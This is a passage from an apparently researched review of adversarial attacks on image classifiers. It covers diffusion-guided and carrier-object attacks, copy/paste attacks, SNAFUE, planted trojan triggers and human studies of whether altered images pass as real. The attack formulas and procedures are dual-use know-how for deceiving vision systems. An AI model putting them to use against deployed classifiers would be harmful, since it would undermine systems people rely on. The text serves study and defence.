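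Zhang, Zhang and Wischik tested their method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, counting any wrong answer from a ResNet-50 as a success. They also showed people each original beside its altered version and asked which one a computer had modified. People who couldn't tell the difference would mistakenly pick the original half the time. As the researchers raised $c$ from 5 to 20, attack success rose from 84.5% to 91.3% and the share of mistaken picks fell from 31.2% to 25.4%. The strongest rival method, which changes colours, succeeded 94.2% of the time, but people picked the original in only 2.6% of its pairs.

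On handwritten digits, the reported success rate against an adversarially trained classifier is 100%, and people still gave 92.6% of the images their original label. A standard norm-bounded attack succeeded 25.3% of the time, with people keeping the original label at a similar rate. However, the attack program discarded failed samples before the test, so the 100% is the success rate among the images it kept, not among all its attempts.

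### From one image to a concept

A model fine-tuned on one photograph can generate few pictures that are both faithful to that photograph and misleading to the classifier. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the single image with a concept, represented as a distribution over pictures of the same thing. This changes only $p_{\text{dis}}$ in the formula. If the concept is one particular long-eared corgi, the attack can show that corgi in any pose, from any angle and against any background.

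They support the idea with a short piece of mathematics. Let $p$ be the victim distribution, and let the distance distribution be $q(x) = e^{-\beta D(x)}/Z(\beta)$, where $D(x)$ is the distance from the centre of the concept and $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A smaller $\beta$ spreads $q$ more widely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions, is

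$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\log p] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_p[D] + \log Z(\beta),$$

and its derivative with respect to $\beta$ is $\mathbb{E}_p[D] - \mathbb{E}_q[D]$. Images that satisfy the classifier usually lie farther from the centre than typical images of the concept, so the derivative is positive, and spreading $q$ more widely reduces the mismatch.

This derivation doesn't ensure that the picture keeps its meaning. Spreading $q$ until it includes photographs of the target would also reduce the mismatch, so keeping the meaning depends on which pictures define the concept. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the mismatch, and it was lower for each of their 26 concepts than for a single image. But they estimated $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which reverses the order of the distributions in the theorem. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the estimates support the general idea but don't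 directly test the theorem.

The concepts came from DreamBooth, a collection of animals, toys and everyday objects with a few photographs of each. Zhang and colleagues generated 30 more pictures per object to vary the setting, fine-tuned a diffusion model on them, and attacked a ResNet-50 with 30 randomly chosen target classes. For each of the 780 combinations, they drew ten samples and kept the best. The classifier's top answer was the target in 97.82% of cases, compared with 59.23% for the single-image version. Other networks rarely made the same mistake. The best transfer rate was 11.54%, even when the target only had to be among a network's five highest-ranked classes.

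When the classifier ranked the target equally high for several samples, the researchers could keep the sample with the lowest or the highest confidence in the target. In their user study, the low-confidence choice received a similarity score of 0.97, the high-confidence choice 0.88 and the single-image attack 0.80. Similarity scores from the network CLIP, however, were highest for the single-image attack. Comparing whole images probably isn't a fair test of whether the corgi is still the same corgi, since the concept attack deliberately changes pose and background.

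A concept attack can spread its changes over the viewpoint, pose and background instead of disguising one feature, so there may be no separate object for a person to name. The scene is also new, so a viewer who sees only the result has no original to compare it with.

### Steering to where two classes meet

Collins and colleagues wanted visible features to cause the error. They took the idea from unaltered photographs that fool classifiers, such as those Hendrycks and colleagues collected. These photographs often contain cues that a classifier has learned to associate with the wrong class. For instance, a classifier that relies on the ocean to recognise sharks may misclassify a shark lying on sand. Their method, NatADiff, therefore steers the picture towards the region where the source and target classes meet, in the hope of including enough of the target to mislead a classifier but not a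 person.

The method uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from text. At each step, the program computes three noise predictions, one without a text prompt, one for the source class, and one for a prompt that joins the target and source with "and". Subtracting the prediction without a prompt from the others gives two directions, $v_{\text{source}}$ and $v_{\text{both}}$. The program then combines them as

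$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_{\text{source}} + \mu\,\rho\,v_{\text{both}},$$

where $\omega$ and $\rho$ set the strength of each direction and $\mu$ the balance between them, and it adds the victim's gradient separately. If $\mu$ is zero, this is ordinary classifier guidance.

Before computing the gradient, the program also applies several transformations, such as rotations and crops, to the estimated image and averages the classifier's outputs. Fine adversarial patterns tend not to survive these transformations, so the gradient favours larger features over hidden perturbations. The program also repeatedly adds some noise back and removes it again so that the diffusion model can repair an unnatural picture.

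In the main experiments, Collins and colleagues made 2,000 images per setting. When they attacked a ResNet-50 using random target classes, 96.9% of NatADiff's images fooled it. Ordinary classifier guidance did slightly better, at 99.6%, but its images transferred less well to the eight other networks, where the average error rate was 31.4%, compared with 51.8% for NatADiff. Adversarially trained networks were no safer than the others. When the program instead chose the target class with the name most similar to the source class's, NatADiff fooled the ResNet-50 99.3% of the time. Some of those errors are mild, such as mistaking one dog breed for a similar one.

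These success rates need careful reading because Collins and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, even in the experiments with a chosen target. Their baseline error rate of 5.7% comes from ordinary photographs, not from unattacked Stable Diffusion pictures. Ordinary guidance changes Stable Diffusion's pictures very little, yet other networks misclassified almost a third of the guided pictures, so many of the generated pictures may have been hard to classify before any attack. For ViT-H, a large network, the targeted attacks also produced visible artefacts, which the researchers say inflated the success rate.

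NatADiff's features are meant to resemble the target class, whereas Casper and colleagues define a disguised feature as one that does not. Collins and colleagues kept $\mu$ at 0.2 because higher values sometimes made the target class itself appear in the image.

### Adding a second object

In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) keep a main subject for people to recognise and add a less prominent object, the carrier, to the background. If the subject is a dog and the target is "ambulance", the carrier might be a slightly blurred minivan some way behind the dog. Strong guidance can damage the subject, but changing the carrier can also raise the classifier's confidence in the target.

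They begin with a picture of a particular subject from DreamBooth. A segmentation network called SAM3 marks the subject's outline, and an image generator called FLUX makes a background with the carrier in it. They then use one of three procedures:

- **Composite, then attack.** The program generates a separate background and pastes the subject into it. It partly converts the finished picture back into noise, and then removes the noise again under the classifier's guidance.
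- **Inpaint, then attack.** FLUX redraws only the area around the subject to add the carrier. The program then attacks the result in the same way.
- **Joint inpainting.** The program applies the guidance while FLUX is redrawing the background. After each guided step, it blends the original subject region back in.

The carrier can be one of three kinds. A non-target carrier belongs to another class that looks somewhat similar, such as a minivan for "ambulance", a yurt for "fountain" or a balloon for "airliner". A hybrid carrier adds features of the target, such as a school bus's yellow paint on a different vehicle. A target carrier shows the target itself, such as an ambulance behind the dog, so the classifier's answer is partly right. Only the non-target carrier is clearly a disguise, and some are weaker disguises than others. A reddish-brown horse, for example, already looks similar to a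 zebra.

Not every image in the carrier experiments contains a visible disguise, because FLUX doesn't always draw what the prompt describes. Jiang and colleagues check for the carrier with a classifier and, if necessary, a vision-language model, and try again if it is missing. After a limited number of failures, they keep the best attempt. In one example, the carrier for a cat was a coffee mug, but none of the four attempts had a recognisable mug. Even when the carrier is drawn well, the pasted subject can cover it.

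### Why a carrier can spare the subject

The explanation depends on how the program scales the guidance. At each step, it computes the gradient $g$ of the target loss over all $n$ numbers in the picture's latent and divides $g$ by its root-mean-square size. The result always has length $\sqrt{n}$, whatever the size of $g$. The program multiplies this by a guidance strength $\lambda$ and the current noise level $\sigma$, then adds it to the generator's update. The total size of the guidance at a given step is therefore fixed, and the regions of the picture share it.

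Jiang and colleagues split the gradient into parts for the subject, $g_S$, the carrier, $g_C$, and the rest of the picture, $g_R$. These regions don't overlap, so the squared lengths of the parts add up to the squared length of the whole. Without a carrier, the push on the subject has length

$$\|\delta_S\| = \lambda\sigma\sqrt{n}\;\frac{\|g_S\|}{\sqrt{\|g_S\|^2+\|g_R\|^2}},$$

and with a carrier it has length

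$$\|\delta_S\| = \lambda\sigma\sqrt{n}\;\frac{\|g_S\|}{\sqrt{\|g_S\|^2+\|g_C\|^2+\|g_R\|^2}}.$$

The numerators are equal, and the second denominator is larger whenever the carrier's gradient isn't zero. The push on the subject is therefore smaller, as the theorem states.

Suppose the gradient has length 3 in the subject and 4 in the rest of the picture. The whole gradient has length $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, and the subject's part of the normalised update is 3/5, or 0.60. A carrier with a gradient of length 12 raises the total to $\sqrt{9+144+16}=13$ and cuts the subject's part to 3/13, or 0.23. The subject changes 62% less at that step, though the classifier is just as sensitive to it. An attacker could multiply the guidance strength by 2.6 before the subject changed as much as it did without the carrier. A carrier with a gradient of length 1 would hardly help, because the subject's part would still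 be $3/\sqrt{26}$, or 0.59.

The theorem assumes that the subject's gradient, the rest of the picture's gradient, the number of latent values and the guidance coefficient $\lambda\sigma$ are all the same with and without the carrier. Jiang and colleagues say that this is an analytical comparison and that real pairs of pictures need not satisfy this assumption. A real carrier replaces part of the scenery, and a classifier's gradient at one place depends on the whole picture. If a carrier of length 2 replaced some scenery and reduced the rest of the picture's gradient from 4 to 1, the subject's part would rise from 0.60 to $3/\sqrt{14}$, or 0.80. The theorem also describes only a single step, and a smaller push at each step doesn't guarantee that the subject looks the same at the end. Without the normalisation, adding a carrier under the same assumption wouldn't change the push on the subject.

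### How well the subject survives

Jiang and colleagues paired 20 subjects, including cats, dogs, a backpack and a teapot, with 30 target classes, for 600 pairs in total. They attacked a ResNet-50 classifier. The version without a carrier was Zhang and colleagues' concept attack, rebuilt with FLUX. To measure damage, they cut out the subject before and after the attack and compared the two with DINOv3, a network that summarises an image's appearance as a vector. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in exactly the same direction. An attack succeeded if the classifier's top answer was the target class. The strong setting uses ten times the standard guidance strength.

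| Guidance | Procedure | Carrier | Success | Subject similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Direct attack | None | 93.3% | 0.953 |
| Standard | Composite, then attack | Non-target | 96.5% | 0.986 |
| Standard | Inpaint, then attack | Non-target | 95.0% | 0.980 |
| Standard | Joint inpainting | Non-target | 29.7% | 0.996 |
| Strong | Direct attack | None | 100% | 0.793 |
| Strong | Composite, then attack | Target | 100% | 0.935 |
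| Strong | Inpaint, then attack | Target | 100% | 0.981 |

The clearest evidence that a second object, the carrier, can protect the subject comes from the strong setting, where all three attacks succeeded every time and differed only in how much they damaged the subject. The subject's outline changed about equally little in all three, so the difference was mostly in its surface appearance. But both carriers in that comparison showed the target class itself, so it is unclear how well a disguised carrier would protect the subject at that strength. At standard strength, carriers that didn't show the target class also helped, though the subject was already in good condition without a carrier.

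For the inpaint-then-attack procedure with a target carrier, Jiang and colleagues report the same similarity, 0.9809, at both guidance strengths, while the overlap of the subject's outlines fell from 0.993 to 0.970. This is puzzling because a tenfold increase in guidance would normally change both scores. However, the two scores measure different things, and the identical similarity values may be a coincidence.

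The carrier alone didn't cause most of the errors. In 589 of the 600 composites with a non-target carrier, the target was not among the classifier's top five classes before the attack, and the attack brought it into the top five in 99.5% of those cases. With target carriers, the target was in the top five in 278 of 600 pictures after inpainting but before any attack. Jiang and colleagues found that carriers that looked more like the target tended to transfer better, and that covering the carrier undid about half of the successful composite attacks. They also found that people almost always chose the subject as the main content.

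Joint inpainting preserved the subject best but was by far the weakest attack with a non-target carrier, succeeding 29.67% of the time. Its success rate rose to 74.17% when the carrier showed the target. Its high similarity can be explained without the theorem, because the program restores the subject after each guided step. The low success rate with a non-target carrier may mean that the other procedures work partly by making small changes to the subject, which joint inpainting mostly undoes. This is only a guess, since the procedures also differ in when and how strongly they apply the guidance.

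Jiang and colleagues also compared their method with a version of NatADiff that they adapted to FLUX and to particular subjects. At standard strength, the classifier ranked the target class first in 31.83% of cases. At high strength, this rose to 98.83%, with a subject similarity of 0.746. They could compute that similarity for only 306 of the 600 pairs, because SAM3 had to find the subject in both the attacked picture and the one made without adversarial guidance. At standard strength, SAM3 found the subject in both pictures in 409 pairs. In 157 of the other 191, it missed the subject even in the unattacked picture, so the attack can't have removed it.

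The missing subjects make the comparison hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that excluding them probably makes NatADiff look better at preserving the subject than it was. But many of the failures came from the adapted generator, which sometimes merged the target's shapes and textures into the subject before the classifier had any influence. Collins and colleagues also designed NatADiff to preserve a class such as "teapot", whereas this test required it to preserve one particular teapot.

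## Does the visible object fool the classifier, or a pattern inside it?

Suppose a patch that looks like a crane makes a classifier report a pufferfish. One possible explanation, the object explanation, is that the classifier has wrongly learned to associate something people can see, such as a long-necked bird, with pufferfish. Another, the pattern explanation, is that the bird makes no difference and the classifier responds to fine patterns in the feathers that people ignore.

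If the visible crane fools the classifier, a photograph of a real crane might cause the same mistake, and the classifier's developers have found a fault they can describe. But if a pattern inside the crane is responsible, the crane only disguises the pattern, and developers can't learn about the fault from it. Many patches probably involve both. Some features fall in between, such as the crane patch's pufferfish-like colouring, which people can see but don't use to recognise the crane.

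### Useful patterns that people don't see

The pattern explanation is more plausible if classifiers use features that people don't. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers also use "non-robust features", which predict the class well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. For example, photographs of cats might tend to contain a faint texture that photographs of dogs lack. Training rewards correct answers, whether the classifier gets them from the texture or from whiskers.

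In a well-known experiment, researchers altered pictures very slightly to make a network report a chosen wrong class, then labelled each picture with that class. A dog that the network now took for a cat was labelled "cat", though people still saw a dog. A new network trained on these pictures did surprisingly well on ordinary photographs. Pictures of dogs can't teach a network what cats look like, so the faint alterations must have contained information that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

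In a reply that year, Preetum Nakkiran optimised alterations to fool one network but not others trained the same way. These alterations hardly transferred, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing, so some adversarial patterns are quirks of a single network. But he had to add a term to the loss to get them, which suggests that ordinary attacks mostly find more general patterns.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that non-robust features help to predict the labels of natural images, and suggests that people miss them because human eyesight is limited or the features are spread throughout the image. It also describes experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which label a computer would give to most of the adversarial images they saw, so some of these patterns may be partly visible. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They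 Are Superposition* (2025) favours a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Changing one feature can then disturb another that is unrelated to it in real photographs.

This debate is mainly about faint changes to whole images. It shows that a hidden pattern could make a patch succeed, but not that one does in any particular case. Casper and colleagues also trained their patches under blur and noise, which should weaken the finest patterns. To find the cause of a particular error, researchers have to replace or remove the suspected object.

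### Replacing the patch with a photograph

In a copy/paste attack, someone pastes one natural image into another to cause an unexpected error. Casper and colleagues used such attacks to check whether their patches worked because of the features people could see or because of "hidden motifs". An ordinary photograph has not been optimised against the network, so if pasting in a photograph of the same object causes the error that the patch suggested, that makes it more likely that the patch worked because of the visible object.

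They first generated features that made many images of a source class look like the target class. They then looked for motifs in these features that resembled natural objects, and pasted photographs of those objects into images of the source class. For bees and flies, the features contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. Pasting one into an image of a bee moved the classifier from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly". Blue features suggested that a blue object could make the network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one, and it did. These are good predictions because few people would have thought of either object without seeing the features.

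The classifier was initially only 55% confident in "bee", so its answer for this photograph may have been unusually easy to change. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches for most of the attacks. They tested each attack on 50 images and showed the six in which confidence in the target rose most. The examples therefore show that the combination can fool the network, but not how often it does.

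The traffic light also has several visible features, including coloured discs, a dark casing and an upright shape, and its success doesn't show which of them matters. The researchers' original guess was about coloured circles, so the result isn't enough to conclude that the network associates traffic lights themselves with flies.

The error may also depend on the bee. When the researchers optimised features to make the classifier label photographs of traffic lights as flies, the features looked different from those optimised for photographs of bees. They then pasted natural images of bees into photographs of traffic lights, but didn't claim that the results were necessarily adversarial. In later work, Casper and colleagues reported that these examples failed to produce the intended error.

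For comparison, they generated images that maximised the network's output for "fly" without using photographs of bees. They found little in them that resembled a traffic light. The corresponding images for African elephants were no bluer than those for Indian elephants. Someone who studied each class separately would probably have missed both combinations.

The copy/paste test is also limited for disguised attacks because Casper and colleagues took their ideas for objects from patches made without the disguise terms. We therefore can't infer from the traffic light how the crane patch works. Testing that patch would require pasting in photographs of cranes with various colours and poses. If the photographs made the network classify the image as a pufferfish, that would support the object explanation, but a failure wouldn't establish the pattern explanation, because the photographs might lack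 some visible detail of the patch.

### What ordinary pictures of the target rule out

A typical small picture of the target would not have worked as well as an optimised patch, since such pictures gave an average confidence in the target of only 0.0024. Confidence spread evenly over 1,000 classes would be 0.001 for each class.

This result doesn't rule out a hidden resemblance to the target, because optimised pufferfish-like colours could be much more effective than the colours in a typical pufferfish photograph. It also doesn't provide a baseline for the disguise, which would require ordinary photographs of cranes.

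A few photographs could also be far more effective than the average. If one picture in a hundred raised the network's confidence to 0.2 and the rest had no effect, the average would be only 0.002, but an attacker could search for the one that worked.

### Removing the carrier

If an attack needs a visible object, removing the object should stop it. Jiang and colleagues tested this on their composites, made by pasting the subject into a background containing the secondary object, or carrier. They located the carrier by hand and painted its visible part white, leaving the subject unchanged. They could do this for 1,163 of 1,200 images. In the other 37, the subject covered the carrier or they couldn't locate it reliably.

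The network's raw score for the target fell in 98.3% of the images, and removing more of the carrier tended to lower it further. Of the 1,130 successful attacks, 597 (52.8%) no longer produced the target. In one picture of a dog, the probability of "ambulance" fell from 11.47% to 0.75%, and its rank fell from first to tenth.

The other 533 attacks still worked, so many did not depend on the visible carrier. Attacks also failed at similar rates whether the carrier showed the target class itself (54.6%) or something else (51.0%). If the attacks relied mainly on the carrier's recognisable appearance, then when the target class was "ambulance", removing an ambulance should presumably have caused more failures than removing a minivan.

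Whitening removes both the object and any pattern inside it, so the 597 failures are compatible with either explanation. A white area can also disturb a classifier by itself, especially when the classifier's confidence in the target was as low as 11%. Jiang and colleagues don't report a control in which they whitened an equally large area of background that contained no carrier.

Their comparison of composites with non-target carriers before and after the attack is more informative. Before the attack, most of these images already contained a visible carrier, but the network hardly ever ranked the target among its top five classes. The carrier's ordinary appearance was therefore rarely enough to put the target in the top five.

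Five other networks ranked the target in their top five for only 7.23% of the same attacked images, on average. If ordinary-looking minivans had caused the errors, these networks would probably have made them more often. Predictive features like those Ilyas and colleagues described should also transfer fairly well, because other networks can learn them from similar photographs. The attacks may therefore have relied more on quirks of the ResNet-50 they targeted. However, Jiang and colleagues didn't test this directly, and the attack may have made visible changes as well as fine ones.

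### Searching for natural features automatically

Researchers designed the early copy/paste attacks by inspecting images and guessing which objects might work. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their method, SNAFUE, uses optimised patches to find ordinary pictures that the network under attack represents similarly to the patches. They tested it on a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50.

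1. The program optimises patches that make the source class look like the target and keeps the ten strongest.
2. It passes these patches and 265,457 ordinary pictures through the network. For each, it records the activations just before the final layer. This list of numbers is called an embedding.
3. It gives more weight to stronger patches and to activations that vary little between patches. An activation's weight is $1-\sigma/\mu$, where $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across the patches and $\mu$ its mean, or zero if $\sigma/\mu$ exceeds 1. With three patches, values of 4, 5 and 6 would give a weight of 0.8, while values of 0, 0 and 9 would give zero.
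4. It selects the 300 ordinary pictures whose embeddings point in the direction most similar to that of any patch. It leaves out pictures for which the network ranks the target among its top ten classes.
5. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 source images at random positions and keeps the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

The network determines which pictures count as similar, so a person still has to decide what the final ten have in common, though this is often easy. Pictures of cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and pictures of young children made it label bicycles built for two as tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute both errors to biases in the training data, and others, such as an association between black-and-white birds and killer whales, to the way the network represents images. Ten pictures of different cats that cause the same error are better evidence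 that the visible object fools the classifier than one traffic light is.

Other sets are ambiguous. The pictures that made the network mistake a redbone for a vizsla, both breeds of dog, variously contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and it was unclear which of these mattered. The researchers also tried to automate the descriptions, using a captioning network to label the pictures and ChatGPT to summarise the captions. This worked for the cats and children but missed the black-and-white colouring of the birds. People were clearly better at describing the sets than these 2022 models.

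SNAFUE found successful natural patches for all nine earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet that Casper and colleagues knew of. In most cases, the patches resembled the objects people had found. For a broader test, the researchers paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with, and kept ten natural patches per pair.

| Test | Natural patches | Worked on at least half the source images |
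|---|---|---|
| Similar classes | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) |
| Similar classes, best patch per pair | 5,000 | 963 (about 19%) |
| Clothing mistaken for traffic-related objects | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |

For the similar classes, they also tested patches cut from the centres of ordinary target-class pictures, keeping the same proportion after screening. Of these, 10.4% worked at least half the time, somewhat more than SNAFUE's patches, which the program had filtered to exclude the target. The 10.4% isn't directly comparable with the earlier average of 0.0024, because the later test used similar classes, selected the best patches and made them larger, covering about 15% of the image instead of about 6%.

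Some of SNAFUE's successes weren't real disguises. For instance, to make the network classify a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant, the program chose pictures of African elephants, which passed the filter because they belonged to a different class. In all but one of the 5,000 pairs of similar classes, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one source image. With so many combinations to try, a single striking example is weak evidence of a general association.

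The test with clothing and traffic-related objects was meant to explore how a vehicle might fail to detect a pedestrian. The optimised patches usually worked on more than half the source images, but only one natural patch out of 1,000 did. One would expect this if the optimised patches relied on something that natural objects lack. However, SNAFUE can only find objects in its library, and it may miss some of those. Casper and colleagues say the result could reflect a limit of SNAFUE or of copy/paste attacks in general.

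### Checking a diagnosis against a known fault

Researchers usually don't know what causes a classifier's errors, so they can't easily check their explanations. Casper and colleagues therefore planted faults, known as trojans, in the network for their human test, each set off by a visible trigger. Four of the twelve triggers were pasted patches, four were visual styles such as wood grain, and four were natural objects: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a doughnut. For the natural objects, the researchers relabelled training pictures that already contained them.

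The fork itself therefore fools the classifier by design, because the network had learned to associate forks with cicadas. Even so, the fork caused the intended error in only 30.8% of validation tests. The highest rate for any of the four natural objects was 42.8%, while the pasted patches reached at least 92%.

SNAFUE was one of the best methods in the human test, but no method succeeded with the visual styles. People can therefore miss a visible cause when they look at an optimised image, so if they can't name an object in a patch, that is only weak evidence for the pattern explanation. Casper and colleagues also warn that planted associations tend to be strong, which may make them easier to find than a network's natural faults.

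They used the planted patches to test 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image responsible for a classification. Most had difficulty locating the patch better than a simple edge detector did. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, consistently did better on both networks they tested. This gives some support to removal tests like the one with whitened carriers. It is also a reason to be cautious about the heat maps from Jiang and colleagues, which show the evidence for "ambulance" concentrated on a minivan. Jiang and colleagues say that such maps don't establish a cause.

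*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) used the same set of planted faults and added four secret natural triggers. A modified method for making feature-level patches beat all earlier results on the original faults. One entrant used SNAFUE on the secret triggers and correctly identified a spoon, but guessed a barrel when the trigger was a carrot and a white dog when it was a chair.

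*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) applies similar ideas to security, searching for planted triggers that people could wear, such as sunglasses, hats and fake moustaches. For each answer the network can give, the program looks for a trigger and measures how often it fools the network. If the rate for any answer exceeds a threshold, the program reports a trojan. The researchers compare this with a brute-force search that pastes candidate objects onto images at many positions and sizes.

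A clean network can have similar weaknesses that nobody planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American research programme on detecting trojans, calls these "natural vulnerabilities" and raises the concern that a detector could mistake them for a deliberate attack. The bee and the traffic light show why this could happen. Even if a copy/paste test shows that an object reliably causes an error, it can't show whether the network learned the association by accident or because someone planted it.

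## What makes a disguise convincing to people?

Suppose an attacker puts a minivan some way behind a dog so that a classifier reports an ambulance. People might say the picture shows a dog, as the attacker intended. They might also believe that nobody has altered it, or fail to notice the minivan at all. Researchers need a different question to test each of these. They can ask people what the picture shows, or whether it looks altered. To find out whether people notice the minivan, they would have to show the picture without any hint and then ask what else was in it.

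A picture can pass one test and fail another. The bee with a traffic light would probably pass the naming test but look altered. An ordinary minivan in a street scene could do better, because people might notice it and still have no reason to think anyone had altered the picture. Faint noise isn't a disguise, though it usually passes all three tests.

### What people call the picture

The naming test is the easiest to pass. Jiang and colleagues gave it to human annotators, who judged all 5,400 images from the attacks that used a carrier, such as the minivan. For each image, they chose the "most relevant option describing the primary subject" from four labels in random order: the intended subject, the attack's target and two distractors. The annotators didn't know how each image had been made or how the classifier had labeled it.

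Three annotators judged each image, and the majority chose the intended subject for 5,398 of the 5,400 images. Individually, the annotators chose it between 99.74% and 99.93% of the time. The attack failed to make the target the classifier's top answer in about a fifth of the images. Among the roughly 4,300 images where it succeeded, the majority chose the intended subject for all but at most two.

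This doesn't show that annotators failed to notice the carrier. Someone who saw a dog in front of a minivan would choose "dog" as the primary subject even if they saw the minivan clearly. "Minivan" probably wasn't an option, since the target's label was "ambulance". When the carrier was an actual ambulance, annotators could have chosen it but almost never did, so it was less prominent than the dog, though they may still have seen it clearly. No one asked them whether the image looked altered.

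The question was also easy, because people can choose the right label even for a badly distorted subject. A distorted teapot still looks more like a teapot than a zebra. Song and colleagues set a harder test by also letting workers answer that a digit belonged to no class. In the carrier study, the same three people seem to have judged all 5,400 images. Those images showed only 20 subjects, so the three may have learned which answers to expect.

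Jiang and colleagues also left attacks without carriers out of the human test, so the result can't show that a carrier helps people recognise the subject. The test covered only the standard guidance strength, at which subjects were in good condition even without a carrier.

### The crane and the pufferfish

The naming test can also apply to the inserted feature alone. For example, what people would call the crane patch with a pufferfish's colouring probably depends on how large it appears and what they already know.

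Shrinking a picture removes fine details before it removes broad areas of colour. If a picture shrinks from 224 pixels across to 56, a line 2 pixels wide, such as a thin leg or the tip of a beak, becomes half a pixel wide and blends into its surroundings. An area of colour 40 pixels wide is still 10 pixels wide. A person may therefore see a crane when the patch fills the screen but only a mottled shape when it is a small square in a photograph.

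The disguise terms in the loss don't remove every trace of the target. Colours that barely affect the auxiliary classifiers can stay in the patch if the attack loss favours them for raising the victim's confidence. People may overlook such colours because they recognise a crane mainly by its outline. Casper and colleagues found that the disguise was generally much more prominent than the target in their patches.

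Knowing the target changes what people look for. Someone who is told the target is "pufferfish" will probably search the patch for spots and spines, and may find something like them in a crane's feathers, while someone who hasn't been told has no reason to search. Casper and colleagues could have been too strict about leftover colours because they knew every target, or too quick to accept the disguise because they had designed the patches to be disguised.

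They recommended studying human responses to such patches. In a simple study, researchers could show participants each patch at both sizes, tell only half of them the target, and ask everyone to name what they see.

### Whether people think a picture is altered

A picture that passes the naming test can still look fake. Fazlija and colleagues tested this with 346 online participants in six experiments, one for each attack. Three attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the image's hue and saturation, while NCF and cAdv recolour particular regions. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models. AdvPP is the method by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik that multiplies two densities. None of the six is designed to insert a disguised object, so the results concern altered images in general.

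Before the main task, participants took a test for colour blindness. They then had to pick out the altered image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had made these alterations by hand to avoid favouring any attack. In the main task, each participant saw 106 images one at a time: 50 real photographs, 50 attacked images and 6 attention checks. They rated each on a scale from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real", with 0 for "unsure". The program drew the images at random, so participants didn't compare an altered image with its original.

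Studies often use a difference test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. A study with too few participants can miss a real difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that altered images look as real as photographs. For example, a small study might find a gap of 0.3 points between real and altered images, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.7. The interval includes zero, so the test finds no difference, but the gap could still be quite large. A researcher who wanted to claim that an attack was invisible would therefore benefit from running a small study.

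Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the two kinds of image look different. If $\mu_{\text{real}}$ and $\mu_{\text{altered}}$ are the average ratings, the data must rule out both

$$\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{altered}} < -0.2 \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{altered}} > 0.2.$$

To pass, a study's whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The small study above would fail. A large study with an interval from 0.02 to 0.10 would pass because a gap that small hardly matters, even though a difference test would detect it.

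They chose the margin of 0.2 by simulation. For each colour attack, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from the people they had tested and calculated each group's average rating for real photographs. The largest difference between a group's average and the full average was 0.193. The margin is therefore about the largest change that the choice of participants caused in these simulations, and it doesn't measure how large a gap must be to affect someone's behaviour.

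| Attack | Average for altered images | Average for real images | Gap (before rounding) | Altered images that GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90.2% |
| NCF | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29.5% |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61.4% |

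All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failing it doesn't prove that people can see a difference, but the smallest gap is more than five times the margin, which leaves little doubt that they can. A seventh attack, which used other networks to make images that would transfer to the victim, also failed. It did about as well as AdvPP, with its altered images averaging −0.52 and the real ones 0.49.

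More sophisticated attacks weren't always more convincing. SemanticAdv is the simplest of the six, yet its images were rated higher on average than those of every other attack except AdvPP. Each attack left its own visible signs. NCF often spread strong colours over the whole image, and DiffAttack could leave unrealistically smooth textures or damage written text. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed parts of the background. ACA produced new images that only vaguely resembled the originals, and their main object was often rather abstract. Some of ACA's images might also fail the naming test, but the participants didn't have to name anything.

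The real photographs came from the same collection in every experiment, but their average rating ranged from 0.59 alongside AdvPP's images to 1.03 alongside NCF's. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments also spent longer on each image, a little over 8 seconds compared with about 6 in the others. People apparently become less sure about real images when altered ones are hard to spot. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that NCF's changes may be so obvious that they make unaltered photographs easier to recognise. The gap between the real and altered images' ratings is therefore a better measure of an attack than the altered images' rating alone, and by that measure ACA is slightly more convincing than SemanticAdv.

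### How suspicious the participants were

The participants were looking for alterations from the start. The study was titled "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and half of the main images were altered. The instructions explained common signs of editing, and participants could earn a place on a leaderboard by answering correctly. People who glance at a picture while doing something else would probably notice less.

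Under the instructions, participants also had to count unusual colours as alterations, even if the colours were consistent across the image, as in a greyscale picture. An ordinary photograph with a social media filter should therefore get a low rating. The low ratings show that attacked images look edited, but not that people would suspect an attack.

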